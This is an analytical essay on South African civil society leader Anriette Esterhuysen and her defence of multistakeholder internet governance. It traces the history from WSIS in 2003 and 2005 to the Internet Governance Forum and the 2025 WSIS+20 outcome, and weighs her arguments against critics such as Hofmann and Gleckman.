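# Anriette Esterhuysen's defence of multistakeholder governance for digital and AI policy

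## Who Anriette Esterhuysen is and where multistakeholder governance comes from

Anriette Esterhuysen is a South African computer networking pioneer and civil society leader. She defends the multistakeholder approach to internet policy, in which governments, business, civil society and the technical community all take part in making policy. From 2000 to 2017 she was executive director of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of organisations that use the internet for social justice and development. She has argued her case mostly in and around the United Nations, where many governments would rather decide internet policy among themselves. Some activists in the global South also oppose the approach, because they think it lets large internet companies take over policymaking.

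Esterhuysen came to the subject through activism and library work. She joined the struggle against apartheid in 1980 and did information work for development and human rights organisations in South Africa and Zimbabwe from 1987 to 1992, according to a conference biography, iWeek's *Anriette Esterhuysen*. She then ran SANGONeT, an internet service provider and training centre for South African NGOs, trade unions and community groups. SANGONeT hosted a hub on Fidonet, a network of computers that exchanged batches of messages over phone lines. The hub let universities and NGOs in Malawi, Zambia and Zimbabwe send email to the rest of the world.

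At APC she moved from providing connectivity to working on policy. Her career summary, AfriSIG's *Anriette Esterhuysen*, lists several UN committees, including a group on financing during the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN summit at the centre of this history. The UN Secretary-General later appointed her to chair the Multistakeholder Advisory Group of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting open to all sides. She held the post from 2020 to 2021, according to the CyberPeace Institute. The group's 50 members advise on the programme of the forum's annual meetings, as the appointment notice, United Nations' *Anriette Esterhuysen*, explains, but they do not make internet policy.

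She also convenes the African School on Internet Governance, which APC runs with the African Union Commission and the research organisation Research ICT Africa. APC's *AfriSIG 2026* (2026) reports that the school's fourteenth edition brought 52 fellows to Accra in late October 2026 to examine the opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in African countries.

### The four groups

People who work on internet policy usually divide the participants into four groups, and in 2005 a UN panel, the Working Group on Internet Governance, listed what each one does. Governments make public policy and law, sign treaties and fight cybercrime. Business develops technology, regulates itself to some degree and helps draft laws. Civil society, meaning NGOs, community groups and activists, brings in the views of marginalised people and tries to hold political and market forces to account. The technical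 community develops the internet's standards and runs its core systems. Two of its most often mentioned bodies are the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates domain names and numerical addresses.

In a multilateral process, only governments decide. When the UN General Assembly negotiates a resolution, an NGO may read out a statement, but the diplomats then negotiate the text without it. In a multistakeholder process, NGOs, engineers and companies also take part in the negotiation.

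### Roots before the summit

The practice is older than WSIS. In a mailing list post, *What is MSism?*, Esterhuysen (2014) traced APC's part in it to the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where APC worked with the UN to help activists around the world take part through bulletin boards, newsgroups and email. She wrote that some of these early efforts "did not work well at all". She also objected to the word "multistakeholderism" in the same post.

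Her other example came from her own country, South Africa. Around the first democratic election in 1994, NGOs, business, unions, political organisations, community groups and subject experts drafted policy together in "forums", working closely with the relevant ministry. She thought the forums worked, "perhaps too well", because they began a tradition of aspirational policies that the South African state lacks the capacity to carry out.

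By the time of WSIS, civil society groups in developing countries had a more specific reason to want to take part, which Esterhuysen describes in her 2024 GISWatch essay, *Cornerstone, Achilles heel or “fake news”?*. Getting online then required a fixed telephone line, and many of these groups did not oppose privatisation because they had lost faith that state-owned telephone companies would ever provide affordable lines. But in many countries, governments sold the company before regulation had produced any real competition, so a private monopoly replaced the public one. Many of these "new incumbents" were forerunners of the mobile operators that still dominate internet access for most people in the developing world.

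Donors and international financial institutions, meanwhile, were promoting partnerships between governments and companies as the only workable way to spread the technology. Esterhuysen describes these partnerships as largely top-down and often driven by vendors, with no room for community organisations. She is looking back after twenty years and offers no figures or country cases. But her account helps explain why groups that disliked corporations would support an approach that includes them. Governments and companies had been making arrangements between themselves, and civil society was disappointed with both.

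### Geneva, 2003

WSIS met in two phases, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Drake (2016) recalls that during the preparations for Geneva, officials sometimes barred or ejected non-governmental people from meeting rooms, including the president of ICANN. The account appears in *The Working Group on Internet Governance*, a collection of participants' recollections that APC published.

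The internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter describes one such episode in the same collection. In July 2003 a new working group on the subject met at UNESCO in Paris. The rules admitted only governments, but nobody checked badges, and most of those present came from business, civil society and the technical community. When the group met again in Geneva in September, a delegate asked which body should handle internet governance in future. The United States wanted ICANN, and China wanted the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency run by states. The chair then removed everyone who did not represent a government. Civil society groups called their invitation to the summit a "farce", and some proposed walking out.

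The declaration governments adopted that December was nonetheless a step forward for the people they had shut out. In it, governments accepted that business and civil society had an important role in developing the information society and, "as appropriate, in decision-making processes". Esterhuysen considered this "really quite revolutionary at the time", because it recognised non-state groups as participants in policy as well as in practical projects.

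That fairly describes the sentence she quotes. But elsewhere in the same declaration, governments called policy authority over the internet "the sovereign right of States", and the phrase "as appropriate" did not specify who would decide what was appropriate. Drake found only faint traces of non-governmental influence in the Geneva texts, and civil society was dissatisfied enough to issue its own declaration.

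### The Working Group and its definition

Governments left Geneva unable to agree on what internet governance was or where to negotiate it. As a compromise, they asked the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, to set up a working group. It had 40 members, half from governments and half from outside, all with the same rights. They met four times in Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005, under a rule that nobody could quote them by name.

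Nitin Desai, who chaired the group, had spent a decade managing UN summits on other issues. In his preface to Drake's collection, he recalls having to persuade governments at those summits to make room for NGOs. The internet reversed the problem, he writes, because engineers and private bodies already ran the system and every government except one was outside it. This time the engineers needed reassurance that letting governments in would be useful.

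Members of the Working Group on Internet Governance disagreed widely at first. Some engineers denied that the word "governance" applied to the internet at all, while many developing countries held that only an intergovernmental body could provide it. The group's compromise favoured neither camp. It defined internet governance as governments, business and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures" and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. The definition covered spam, privacy and freedom of expression as well as domain names. In Tunis, the UN's member states adopted the wording unchanged, which is rare for a text that diplomats did not write.

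The dispute was over the phrase "in their respective roles". Kleinwächter writes that government members added it to protect the special status of states in making public policy, and that some saw it as a safeguard for their right to control and censor the internet at home. The same members rejected an amendment under which the groups would work together "on equal footing". Kleinwächter argues that "in their respective roles" cannot justify government supremacy, because the definition also refers to *shared* decision-making procedures. Drake, who wrote the first draft of the definition, calls the phrase "logically extraneous" and a concession made to reach agreement.

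The governments' reading of the documents seems the stronger one. In its report, the group assigned public policymaking to governments, while civil society would be "engaging in policy processes". The group did recommend an equal footing for everyone, but in a proposed "space for dialogue". Its lists of roles fit practice less well, because non-governmental participants at ICANN were already helping to make decisions with international effect. Many governments have insisted on the phrase in UN texts ever since.

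The technical community had its own grievance, since the definition does not mention it. Avri Doria, an engineer who sat on the Working Group, points out in Drake's collection that most states did not then recognise engineers as a stakeholder group. In Tunis, governments acknowledged the "valuable contribution" of the academic and technical communities, but only as people *within* the other groups. Nothing governments signed in 2005 contains the list of four stakeholder groups that is now commonly used.

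### What came out of Tunis

The hardest question at Tunis concerned the root zone, the master list of the internet's top-level domains, such as .com or .za. Only the United States government could authorise changes to it. The Working Group had offered four options without choosing among them. Three would have moved the American role to a new international council, with governments generally in the lead. The fourth, which civil society members proposed, would have created no new oversight body.

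Negotiators deadlocked. Esterhuysen and Karen Banks of APC write in Drake's collection, on what they admit is anecdotal evidence, that civil society delegates then steered the conversation back to the Working Group's idea of a forum. They say the forum became the lowest common denominator that allowed negotiators to "save face and go home". The summit's final text, the Tunis Agenda, set in motion the IGF and a process it called "enhanced cooperation".

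The Tunis Agenda, published by the ITU, gives the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) a broad mandate to discuss public policy, draw attention to emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". The IGF has no oversight function, does not replace existing institutions and cannot make binding decisions. It first met in Athens in 2006 and now has a permanent place in the UN system.

Esterhuysen and Banks regard it as a lesser version of what the Working Group had proposed, with less attention to gender balance and no development agenda. The second complaint goes too far, because the mandate includes advising on how to make the internet more available and affordable in the developing world and helping developing countries build expertise. But governments did drop the Working Group's explicit link to the UN's wider development goals.

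Enhanced cooperation was for the governments that had wanted more than a forum. In the Tunis Agenda, member states recognised a need for it "to enable governments, on an equal footing," to carry out their responsibilities in international internet policy, excluding day-to-day technical matters. Equal footing here means equality between governments, so Malawi would have the same standing as the United States. Member states also agreed to involve all stakeholders, again "in their respective roles", but nobody specified how any of this should work.

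Each side could therefore find its own position in the text. In their 2014 report *Unlocking enhanced cooperation*, Githaiga, Kovacs and Varon Ferraz compared the interpretations of enhanced cooperation that governments had submitted to a UN working group on the subject. India wanted a global platform where governments would decide and others would advise. Saudi Arabia's best example of enhanced cooperation was an ITU group that excluded civil society. Sweden, Finland, Britain and Japan thought the openness of the IGF and ICANN already counted as progress. The working group ended in deadlock, and Esterhuysen served on its successor in 2017 and 2018.

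Esterhuysen's reading of enhanced cooperation is surprisingly sympathetic to governments. In her GISWatch essay, she defines it as a larger and more equal role for governments, and says it makes sense only in light of the vast differences in power between states. Others see it as an attempt to exclude everyone except governments, and she thinks they are often, but not always, right. South Africa is her example of a government with a mixed position. It supports multistakeholder governance at home but opposes it internationally, where it wants states to decide among themselves.

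## What she defends and what she means by equal participation

Esterhuysen set out her position most fully in the GISWatch essay on the legacy of WSIS. The web version identifies its author only as a senior advisor at APC, but the contents page of GISWatch (2024) lists Esterhuysen as the author. She must have written it between April and September 2024, because she discusses the April draft of the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy, and describes the September summit on the compact as upcoming.

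Her main claim is that multistakeholder processes have "in many instances" deepened democratic deliberation, because they bring a wider and often conflicting set of views into policy discussions. But she finds it "very difficult to assert" that global communications governance has become democratic, because more meetings and more participants do not make it so. Ten years earlier, in a chapter of *Beyond NETmundial* (2014), a collection of essays on internet governance, she similarly called the approach a means to democratic governance and "not a substitute for democracy".

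The meaning of "democratic" is disputed. Many governments in the global South use it to mean equality between states. North American and Western European governments that favour the multistakeholder approach mostly avoid the word and say "multistakeholder" instead. Esterhuysen finds this ironic, since they consider themselves mature democracies.

### The argument

No single group builds, runs or controls the internet, and policy about it now affects health, education, trade and human rights. Esterhuysen concluded in 2014 that these issues need so many kinds of expertise that no central body could feasibly decide them all. The people affected by the decisions are also spread across many groups, including people without internet access, who she thinks have at least as much at stake as those who go online every day. A ministry that works alone is therefore likely to miss relevant facts and objections.

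She also expects open debate to show what each side wants. Her example is content moderation, the rules by which social media platforms remove or restrict posts. When governments, regulators and companies negotiate these rules without civil society, activists find it harder to hold any of them to account. She argues that activists who deal directly with the platforms learn where a company's business model limits its commitment to human rights. These discussions can also show whether a government that complains about harmful content really wants to control speech.

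Esterhuysen compares multistakeholder governance with the private meetings between ministers and companies that would otherwise take place. Big business had seats at government tables long before anyone thought of inviting NGOs, she writes: "What is new is the possibility of civil society seats."

From this she concludes that the approach *can* produce better policy and more accountability. According to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakerism in Africa* (2014), she added at a workshop in Istanbul that consultation makes policy last longer and that people comply more readily with rules they believe in. The step from consultation to better results is the least secure part of her argument, because lawmakers may hear every objection and still write a bad law, or write a good one that nobody enforces.

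### What "equal" means

In 2005, government members of the UN working group refused to define internet governance as something all groups do "on equal footing". Esterhuysen does not ask for equality in every respect either. She distinguishes participation and deliberation, where people give evidence and argue over a proposal, from decision making, where someone settles the matter.

She illustrates the difference with the example of a law that would regulate companies. Legislators need to hear from the companies, partly to learn where they will have to force compliance rather than encourage it. NGOs can explain how the law might affect human rights, and small businesses can explain how it might affect their markets. Researchers can report how similar laws have worked elsewhere. The responsible authority then drafts the law, shows how it has considered these contributions, and opens the draft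 to further comment. But "the ultimate decision will rest with the lawmakers".

Her contrasting example is ICANN, where she says the decision-making process itself is multistakeholder. Outsiders do have a much larger part in making policy at ICANN than they would in a legislature, but the groups that develop a policy do not make the final decision on it. *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (Hofmann 2020) describes a process of at least 15 steps, with repeated rounds of public comment, after which the board decides, advised by ICANN's staff.

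Esterhuysen uses the phrase "a relatively equal footing" for national and regional meetings where NGOs and small businesses, which policymakers used to exclude, can now deal directly with officials, regulators and large companies. She is describing how people interact and doesn't mention votes there.

She was blunter in Istanbul, where Lucky Masilela, who worked for a South African domain name registry, asked whether "multistakeholder" implied that the participants were equal. Titi Akinsanmi of Google thought they should be equal and that the final result should reflect this. Esterhuysen, a civil society leader, disagreed: "It's not so much about the equality of stakeholders", she said, and "demanding that won't help us". In her view, it depended on the type of decision or process.

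For Esterhuysen, equal participation means that everyone with a stake in a policy can join the discussion, speak, and get a response from the others. An NGO that reads a statement to diplomats who do not reply has not participated equally. Equal participation does not require that everyone get a vote or that all views count the same. Malcolm (2015) argues similarly in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance* that everyone has an equal right to take part but that their views should seldom carry equal weight. For example, an international body setting privacy standards should listen to Facebook but not let its view override those of governments and civil society.

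Doria, in *Use [and Abuse] of Multistakeholderism in the Internet*, asks for more than Esterhuysen does. She defines equal footing as equivalent status and equal access to both deliberation and decision making, even where roles differ. The legislative process that Esterhuysen describes would not meet Doria's definition.

The word "relatively" matters because an equal chance to speak is less useful to someone who cannot afford to attend or prepare. Doria quotes a 2011 text in which Esterhuysen wrote that governance bodies must recognise differences in power and resources and "try to redress them to achieve legitimacy over time". In 2014 Esterhuysen proposed funding with "no strings attached" for people who could not otherwise take part. She also wanted guidelines for setting agendas, so that weaker groups would not just attend discussions that others had planned.

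### A hearing on mobile prices

In Esterhuysen's example of how this might work, a parliament or regulator calls a public hearing on the cost of getting online. NGOs confront the mobile operators with evidence that their pricing harms poor communities. People from those communities also speak directly to the operators and the regulator, and journalists attend to report it.

Everyone at the hearing can challenge everyone else, but only the regulator or parliament can change the rules. An operator that might have made its case privately now has to make it in front of its customers. She writes that a well-run hearing may lead to the price regulation the NGOs wanted. It could even win the NGOs the support of regulators and operators at a later hearing on licences for community networks, which are local networks that residents run.

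She does not say why an operator that has just lost a dispute over prices would help the people who won it. Perhaps the operator doesn't want to serve remote areas and doesn't mind if someone else does, but it could equally lobby harder next time. The example is also hypothetical, with no country, date or price.

A traditional public hearing could offer most of this. Esterhuysen accepts that inclusive policymaking is an old idea, but she adds that participants must answer one another. In many consultations, each group sends its comments separately to a ministry and never learns what happened to them.

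### Six conditions

Esterhuysen attaches six conditions to her claim. The broadest is that whether a process deepens deliberation depends on how well people design and execute it, not on "whether it is multistakeholder or not". Organisers should always include people, share information with them, help them take part and document the results, though the language, location and agenda will vary. All of this costs money. At a 2024 workshop, transcribed as the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholder Best Practices* (2024), she questioned the belief that the approach saves money by putting everyone in the same room.

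Organisers also have to confront differences in power. She thinks the process can damage democratic deliberation if they gloss over these differences. She told the Istanbul workshop about a government-organised regional forum where most participants were officials and hardly anyone was from civil society. The meeting resolved that only governments could start a multistakeholder process.

Esterhuysen thinks no one should force a consensus, and she regards openly showing differences as one of the most useful results a process can have. In 2024 she suggested that the "true test" of a process was whether it could survive serious disagreement about what to regulate, how, and who should do it.

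Her "fit for purpose" condition is again the distinction between deliberation and decision making. Organisers should say which they are offering. Otherwise, an NGO may arrive expecting to help decide and find that it has only been asked for comments.

One of her conditions concerns what Doria named "multistakeholder groupism", the habit of sorting people into fixed groups regardless of their interests or how an issue affects them. Esterhuysen thinks it "cheapens" participation, because there is as much diversity within each group as between them. For example, a small regional company and a global platform are both classed as "business" but may want opposite things.

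Brazil's internet rights law, the Marco Civil, shows how large these differences can be. In *Beyond NETmundial*, Ronaldo Lemos, one of the law's architects, charted the positions of the main interest groups. Telecoms companies opposed net neutrality, the principle that providers should treat all internet traffic alike. Brazilian internet companies and broadcasters supported it, and global internet companies were neutral, so no single representative could have spoken for business on that question.

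Fixed groups can also leave out the people with most at stake. In Istanbul, Esterhuysen described a remote village with no mobile or fixed connection. Its residents might include traders, teachers and local officials, who belong to several of these groups but aren't heard in any of them. She would start with the issue and then find whoever it affects. For a discussion of gender-based violence on a platform, she would invite the company, feminist organisations, data brokers, regulators and defenders of free expression.

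Finally, each group should have space to meet separately. NGOs in particular have varied interests and need time to work out what they want. In Istanbul she recalled a regulator that received muddled comments from civil society on the switch to digital television and decided it had no reason to listen. NETmundial+10, a 2024 meeting in Brazil, gave each group its own microphone and limited the number of speakers. NGOs had three chances to speak and used a WhatsApp group and a shared document to agree on priorities.

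These last two conditions are hard to satisfy together. Esterhuysen spoke with approval of having four microphones for four groups, which is a fairly pure example of fixed grouping. She acknowledged the problem in 2014, when she wrote that groups sometimes need to agree on a common view but risk suppressing the diversity that makes their participation valuable. She has not offered a rule for when groups should stop seeking a common view.

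### Her objection to the "-ism"

Esterhuysen distrusts the word "multistakeholderism" because so much depends on the particular process. In the 2011 text that Doria quotes, Esterhuysen complained that people used the word "as if it is an established philosophical approach, based on commonly understood principles". She did not think the practice had reached that stage or should try to. In her 2014 mailing list post, she wrote that an "-ism" implies "a degree of systematisation and maturity". She found both lacking in how groups took part in internet governance, and in policy processes where they were supposed to make decisions together.

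This disagreement is about substance as well as style. Raymond and DeNardis (2015) compared five cases in *Multistakeholderism* and found that the participants and their authority over one another varied significantly. Someone who declares support for "multistakeholderism" could be supporting any of these arrangements. Esterhuysen sometimes uses the word herself, usually when arguing about it.

### How well her cases support her

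Her best example is the Local Networks initiative, or LocNet, through which APC and another organisation, Rhizomatica, support community networks. It brought together engineers, regulators, community organisations, researchers, feminists and network operators. Esterhuysen says working this way improved both policy and its implementation, and made LocNet more effective. She adds that APC could not have achieved what it has without the Internet Society, a technical community organisation. A community network would plausibly need both an engineer and a supportive regulator. But she is judging her own organisation's project, and she does not name a law that changed or say how many people gained access.

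Content moderation is weaker evidence. She argues that civil society gains knowledge and relationships from meeting the platforms even if it doesn't get the outcome it wants. That may be true, but by that standard the meetings count as useful whatever the platforms do afterwards. By contrast, an audience member at the Internet Governance Forum workshop in 2024 said that companies had long known about the dangers to women and children online, and that only lawsuits and the threat of fines seemed to make them act.

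Esterhuysen herself raises the most awkward case for her argument, the South African policy forums of the 1990s. By her account the forums worked well, but the state could not implement the policies they produced. None of her six conditions covers this problem, so a process could meet all six and still produce a plan that no ministry has the staff or money to carry out.

These are a practitioner's accounts. None compares a policy made through a multistakeholder process with a similar one that officials made another way, so they cannot show how much difference the approach made.

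The Brazilian law offers somewhat better evidence for one part of her argument. During an 18-month consultation, companies, NGOs, universities and government agencies commented in public and could read one another's contributions. Lemos says this openness made compromise easier. Civil society won on net neutrality but lost on data retention, and the government failed to get a rule requiring companies to store data in Brazil. Congress made the final decision. But Lemos is describing his own project. He also warns that the multistakeholder idea is only a starting point, since the law took about seven years of hard negotiation.

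### Hofmann's objection

Jeanette Hofmann, a German political scientist who took part in WSIS and the IGF as a member of civil society, has made the criticism that Esterhuysen takes most seriously. Hofmann argues that people's political positions don't in practice follow from their formal affiliation, although the multistakeholder approach assumes that they do and that the views of "civil society" or "governments" can therefore be added up. She points out that civil society, the model's keenest supporter, has the most trouble fitting its own members into it.

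Esterhuysen calls this a "useful reality check" and largely concedes it. She answers with the condition about groupism, that organisers should bring in people according to the issue and its effects, and stop treating each group as if it had one opinion. This helps, but someone still has to decide who is affected, and that person gains considerable power over the result. Malcolm suggests that the participants must accept the arrangement as fair, since those who don't can withdraw and leave the process with less legitimacy. A large company or a government can use that threat more effectively than a village that was never invited.

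Hofmann also objects more broadly to the multistakeholder approach. She calls it a "fiction" that gives people goals and a sense of order in *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance* (2016), the article to which Esterhuysen replies. People work hard to make the fiction true, so she doesn't mean that they are only pretending. But in her 2020 version she reports that most case studies of multistakeholder processes find disappointing results. One survey of partnerships for sustainable development found that most failed to create new global rules, improve the implementation of old ones, or do much to include marginalised groups. Supporters rarely conclude that the approach is at fault. She writes that even striking democratic shortcomings at ICANN do not lead participants to question it.

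Esterhuysen replies that if this is a fiction, it is related to the belief that "another world is possible", the motto of the World Social Forum, a gathering of activists against corporate globalisation. She calls that belief an aspiration based on analysis of the world as it is. She also welcomes Hofmann's call for a less reverent debate about the approach's failures. Her aspiration explains why a person might keep trying, but it does not answer the case studies, which are mostly about environmental and development policy and so may not apply to the internet. Hofmann knew of no study that had measured the IGF's impact, so neither woman has the evidence she would need.

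### Could anything count against the approach?

Esterhuysen's first condition, that a process succeeds only when people design it well, makes this harder to settle because a supporter can blame every failure on bad design. Taken literally, her wording also weakens the case for multistakeholder governance, because it suggests that success comes from good design and that including several groups may add little. Her "true test" of surviving disagreement does not help much, since a forum that decides nothing can survive a lot of disagreement.

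Defining good design before looking at the results would avoid this problem. Malcolm offers four questions an outsider could use to do so: whether the right people are taking part, how the process balances their power, whether the organisers and participants are accountable to each other, and whether the discussion has a real link to a decision. Esterhuysen herself asked in *Beyond NETmundial* for independent evaluation that would include people from outside internet governance.

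Her price hearing would be a good test case. Researchers could compare countries whose regulators held open hearings that met Malcolm's criteria with similar countries whose regulators accepted only written comments. If data prices fell just as much in the second group, and communities there were just as likely to get the rules they asked for, that would count against her claim that open hearings make better policy. She could still argue that people have a right to be heard, which does not depend on what happens to prices.

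## Her criticism of governance by governments alone and by large companies

Some governments in the global South equate democracy with equality between states and want states and intergovernmental organisations to oversee the internet. In their view, as Esterhuysen describes it in her GISWatch essay, government-appointed representatives should make the decisions, and companies, engineers and NGOs could only give input. She notes that this view takes the legitimacy of governments for granted.

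There is a good case for governance by governments alone. Governments only advise ICANN, a private non-profit in California, and until 2016 the United States alone could authorise changes to the root zone. In 2025 the UN held WSIS+20, its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society. According to the rights group Global Partners Digital (2025), members of the G77, a bloc of developing countries, complained during the review that governments and companies in the global North increasingly shape decisions that affect poorer countries. A rule of one state, one vote would give those countries some protection.

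Esterhuysen doubts that official delegations reliably speak for their citizens. NGOs in the global South often oppose their own governments over censorship and internet shutdowns, and rely on Northern governments for support. But in the same negotiation, they may side with Southern governments against Northern ones over economic interests or development aid. A delegation that claims to speak for the whole country hides the issues on which its NGOs and government disagree.

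NGOs are not elected either, and some are not genuine NGOs. Esterhuysen recalls that "quasi-NGO" delegates overran civil society's meetings during the second phase of WSIS. Her objection to governance by governments alone is a good reason to hear from people outside the official delegation. It does not show that NGOs should decide in the delegation's place, and she does not ask for that.

She also argues that some states cannot or will not regulate environmental damage. She thinks regulation by states is necessary but will not be enough. "In contexts where states lack the will or the capacity, it is impossible", she writes.

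South Africa's part in WSIS+20 is an example of a government lacking capacity. Research ICT Africa's *Hits and misses*, an unsigned assessment, credits the government with extensive consultation at home. But South Africa also held the 2025 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and its officials were too busy to contribute much to the wording of the WSIS+20 text by the time the first full draft appeared. The assessment suggests that people from civil society, universities and the technical community could have helped if three government departments had coordinated better. This supports Esterhuysen's point about capacity, but a government can add outside experts to its delegation, as many already do, without changing who decides.

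### The Global Digital Compact and the São Paulo steps

Her main recent example of a badly designed process is the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in September 2024. She discussed it in *The WSIS+20 Review*, a 2025 article written with Valeria Betancourt, a colleague at APC. The article adapts a statement APC made at a UN workshop, so it gives the organisation's position as well as her own. Betancourt and Esterhuysen call the compact essentially a multilateral process with outside input as "an add-on". They credit UN officials with "huge efforts" to consult people but say, without citing a survey, that many outside participants, perhaps most, did not find the process interactive or inclusive enough.

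They also say that a common kind of UN consultation, in which NGOs and companies take turns speaking for two minutes each while most governments are absent, is not dialogue. At a UN commission in April 2025, non-governmental participants had registered for a negotiation but did not receive the text under discussion. The secretariat emailed it to them only after civil society delegates complained.

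Betancourt and Esterhuysen would fix such problems with the *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines*, which participants adopted at NETmundial+10 in April 2024. The document contains thirteen general guidelines and twelve process steps. Its drafters wanted people to be able to spot processes that are multistakeholder "only by their name", and also hoped to improve multilateral processes.

The article singles out steps 6, 8 and 11. In step 6, organisers facilitate open dialogue among participants. In a UN consultation, this would mean governments had to attend and respond to what they heard. In step 8, organisers revise the draft after consultation and report how they considered the comments and why. Betancourt and Esterhuysen call this "key", because people lose confidence in a process when their comments "go into a black box". Step 11 is to set up ways to carry out decisions and hold participants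 to their commitments. Betancourt and Esterhuysen apply this to governments too, which should answer for whom they included and what they achieved.

Step 8 would be the easiest for an outsider to check. An NGO that had proposed a clause could look up whether the negotiators used it and, if they did not, read their reason. Step 11 is much harder to apply to a state, because the guidelines provide no penalty and nobody to impose one.

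All three steps leave the final decision with governments. Steps 9 and 10 would go further by involving all relevant stakeholders in reaching agreements and giving the wider community a way to react against outcomes that conflict with its interests. Betancourt and Esterhuysen recommend the guidelines as a whole but do not include these two steps among their examples, which fits Esterhuysen's view that lawmakers should have the last word on a law. She and Betancourt want "better, more inclusive and accountable multilateral governance" and think the multistakeholder approach cannot work well without it.

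### What the UN decided in December 2025

The organisers of the WSIS+20 review tried to do better than the compact. On 29 July 2025, they held an online consultation that governments and everyone else attended together, which Digital Watch calls unusual for a UN process based in New York. Of the 66 speakers, 32 came from civil society and 15 from governments. This time governments were present, but the speakers shared three hours, or less than three minutes each, which left little time for them to respond to one another.

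The negotiations ended with the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which member states adopted on 17 December. Nobody asked for a vote, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20 A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*, although India thought the text was not ambitious enough.

Governments made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations. Its secretariat stays in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, and governments promised it "appropriate staffing and resources" under UN budget procedures. They did not decide how to fund the forum sustainably, but invited the Secretary-General to propose a way. They also asked UN bodies to take the IGF's work into account, but did not give it power to make decisions.

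They changed less on participation. They described internet governance as "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and listed the technical and academic communities beside the other groups, which they had not done in 2005. But they kept the old definition, including the phrase "in their respective roles", and reaffirmed both the sovereign equality of states and enhanced cooperation. They only "take note" of the São Paulo guidelines, a neutral phrase in UN drafting that commits no government to using them.

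The hardest argument was about a space for governments. Some G77 countries wanted a separate forum for governments only, according to the Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025). Research ICT Africa describes the aim differently, at least for South Africa, which it says wanted governments to take a larger part in the IGF itself as a way around the old deadlock. It blames Northern governments for a lack of openness, and the G77 for submitting its proposals late and making no serious effort to work with civil society. The compromise asks the IGF to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", but does not set out how the dialogue should run.

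Esterhuysen responded in April 2026 in *Beyond permanence*, a paper with Concettina Cassa of Italy's digital agency (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026). They recommend that any new arrangement for governments enrich the wider discussion and not become a parallel process. They also warn that permanent status could entrench the forum's existing limitations. The review gave Esterhuysen the permanent forum, but it did not oblige governments to answer the people they consult. If governments use their new dialogue to agree on positions before anyone else speaks, the IGF could end up with its own version of the add-on.

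### Companies and failed markets

Esterhuysen admits in the GISWatch essay that, at the UN, nominal endorsement of the multistakeholder approach has tended to strengthen corporations and weaken civil society. Multinational companies can afford to assign staff to UN agencies, where those staff often meet government delegations. The companies' lawyers and policy experts study draft resolutions and lobby against anything that could harm the companies' interests. Civil society is increasingly limited to observer status, if it gets in at all.

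She saw the same problem in the April 2024 draft of the Global Digital Compact, which called on states and large technology companies to carry out the agreement. In her view, the way it did this removed any suggestion that governments should hold those companies accountable. The UN's financial crisis adds to the risk because it makes private money more attractive.

Her other complaint is about markets. After attending a WSIS+20 event in Geneva in July 2025, she wrote in a collection of signed reflections from Bot Populi (2025) that the chair's report did not acknowledge market failure in extending internet access. Governments had relied on open markets to close the digital divide since WSIS, and she thought they would repeat their mistakes unless they recognised this. The digital industry has grown enormously since 2005, but she says telecoms and the large platforms lack competition.

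The Internet Governance Project gives almost the opposite account of the same twenty years, crediting private investment and commercial markets with most of the growth. It calls the Digital Solidarity Fund, which came out of WSIS, "an abject failure" at connecting Africa. It estimates that at least 90 per cent of the development WSIS called for came from outside governments and multilateral bodies, but gives no source for the number.

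The figures in the UN's outcome document partly support both sides. Internet use rose from just over 15 per cent of the world's population in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, while governments mostly left companies to provide access. But only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 94 per cent in high-income countries. More than 93 per cent of people live within reach of a 4G network, so coverage alone does not explain why a quarter of the world is offline. Price is also a barrier, and weak competition could keep it high. The figures do not separate the effect of weak competition on the gap from the effects of low incomes and a lack of skills.

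Esterhuysen criticises large companies, not business as a whole, and sees smaller companies that struggle to compete with the big platforms as possible allies. In Geneva she was pleased to meet telecoms regulators from developing countries who took market failure seriously and worked with communities on alternatives.

### Corporate capture

Many activists in the global South think the problem is more fundamental than unequal resources. They regard the multistakeholder approach as corporate capture, in which companies control the process that is supposed to govern them. Esterhuysen acknowledges that Southern groups working for social and economic justice generally hold this view, and she calls such capture "a real risk".

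Nandini Chami, deputy director of the research and advocacy group IT for Change, made the argument in the same Bot Populi collection. She and Esterhuysen disagree, though both wrote as members of the Global Digital Justice Forum. Chami thinks faith in multistakeholder collaboration was understandable twenty years ago. Since then, she writes, unquestionable evidence has emerged that digital corporations were complicit in serious human rights violations, and treating them as equal stakeholders in policymaking "seems out of touch with reality". She sees a "gaping democratic deficit" in processes where corporations set the rules for the global digital economy. She prefers a UN mechanism that listens to people and accounts for its response, along with levies on the corporations to pay for development.

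Harris Gleckman, a former UN trade official, gives a more detailed version in a 2023 paper that shares its title, *Multistakeholderism*, with Raymond and DeNardis's study. He writes that companies first influenced the UN through their home governments and trade associations. From the 1992 Earth Summit onwards, they spoke to governments directly in international meetings. Governments and civil society could still dismiss what they said as corporate opinion, and the World Health Organization shut tobacco and infant formula companies out of discussions about their products. Gleckman argues that companies then turned to multistakeholder bodies, whose proposals don't look like a company's because NGOs, academics and officials chosen by the founders also take part.

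Gleckman's example is Sustainable Energy for All, a multistakeholder body hosted by the UN Secretary-General. UN member states had set a goal of "affordable, reliable, sustainable, and modern energy for all", but Gleckman says the new body dropped the word "affordable" from its terms of reference. He also objects that executives in these groups do not have to disclose conflicts of interest, and that calling everyone a "stakeholder" hides the difference between a state, which has legal duties to people, and a company, which is trying to sell to them.

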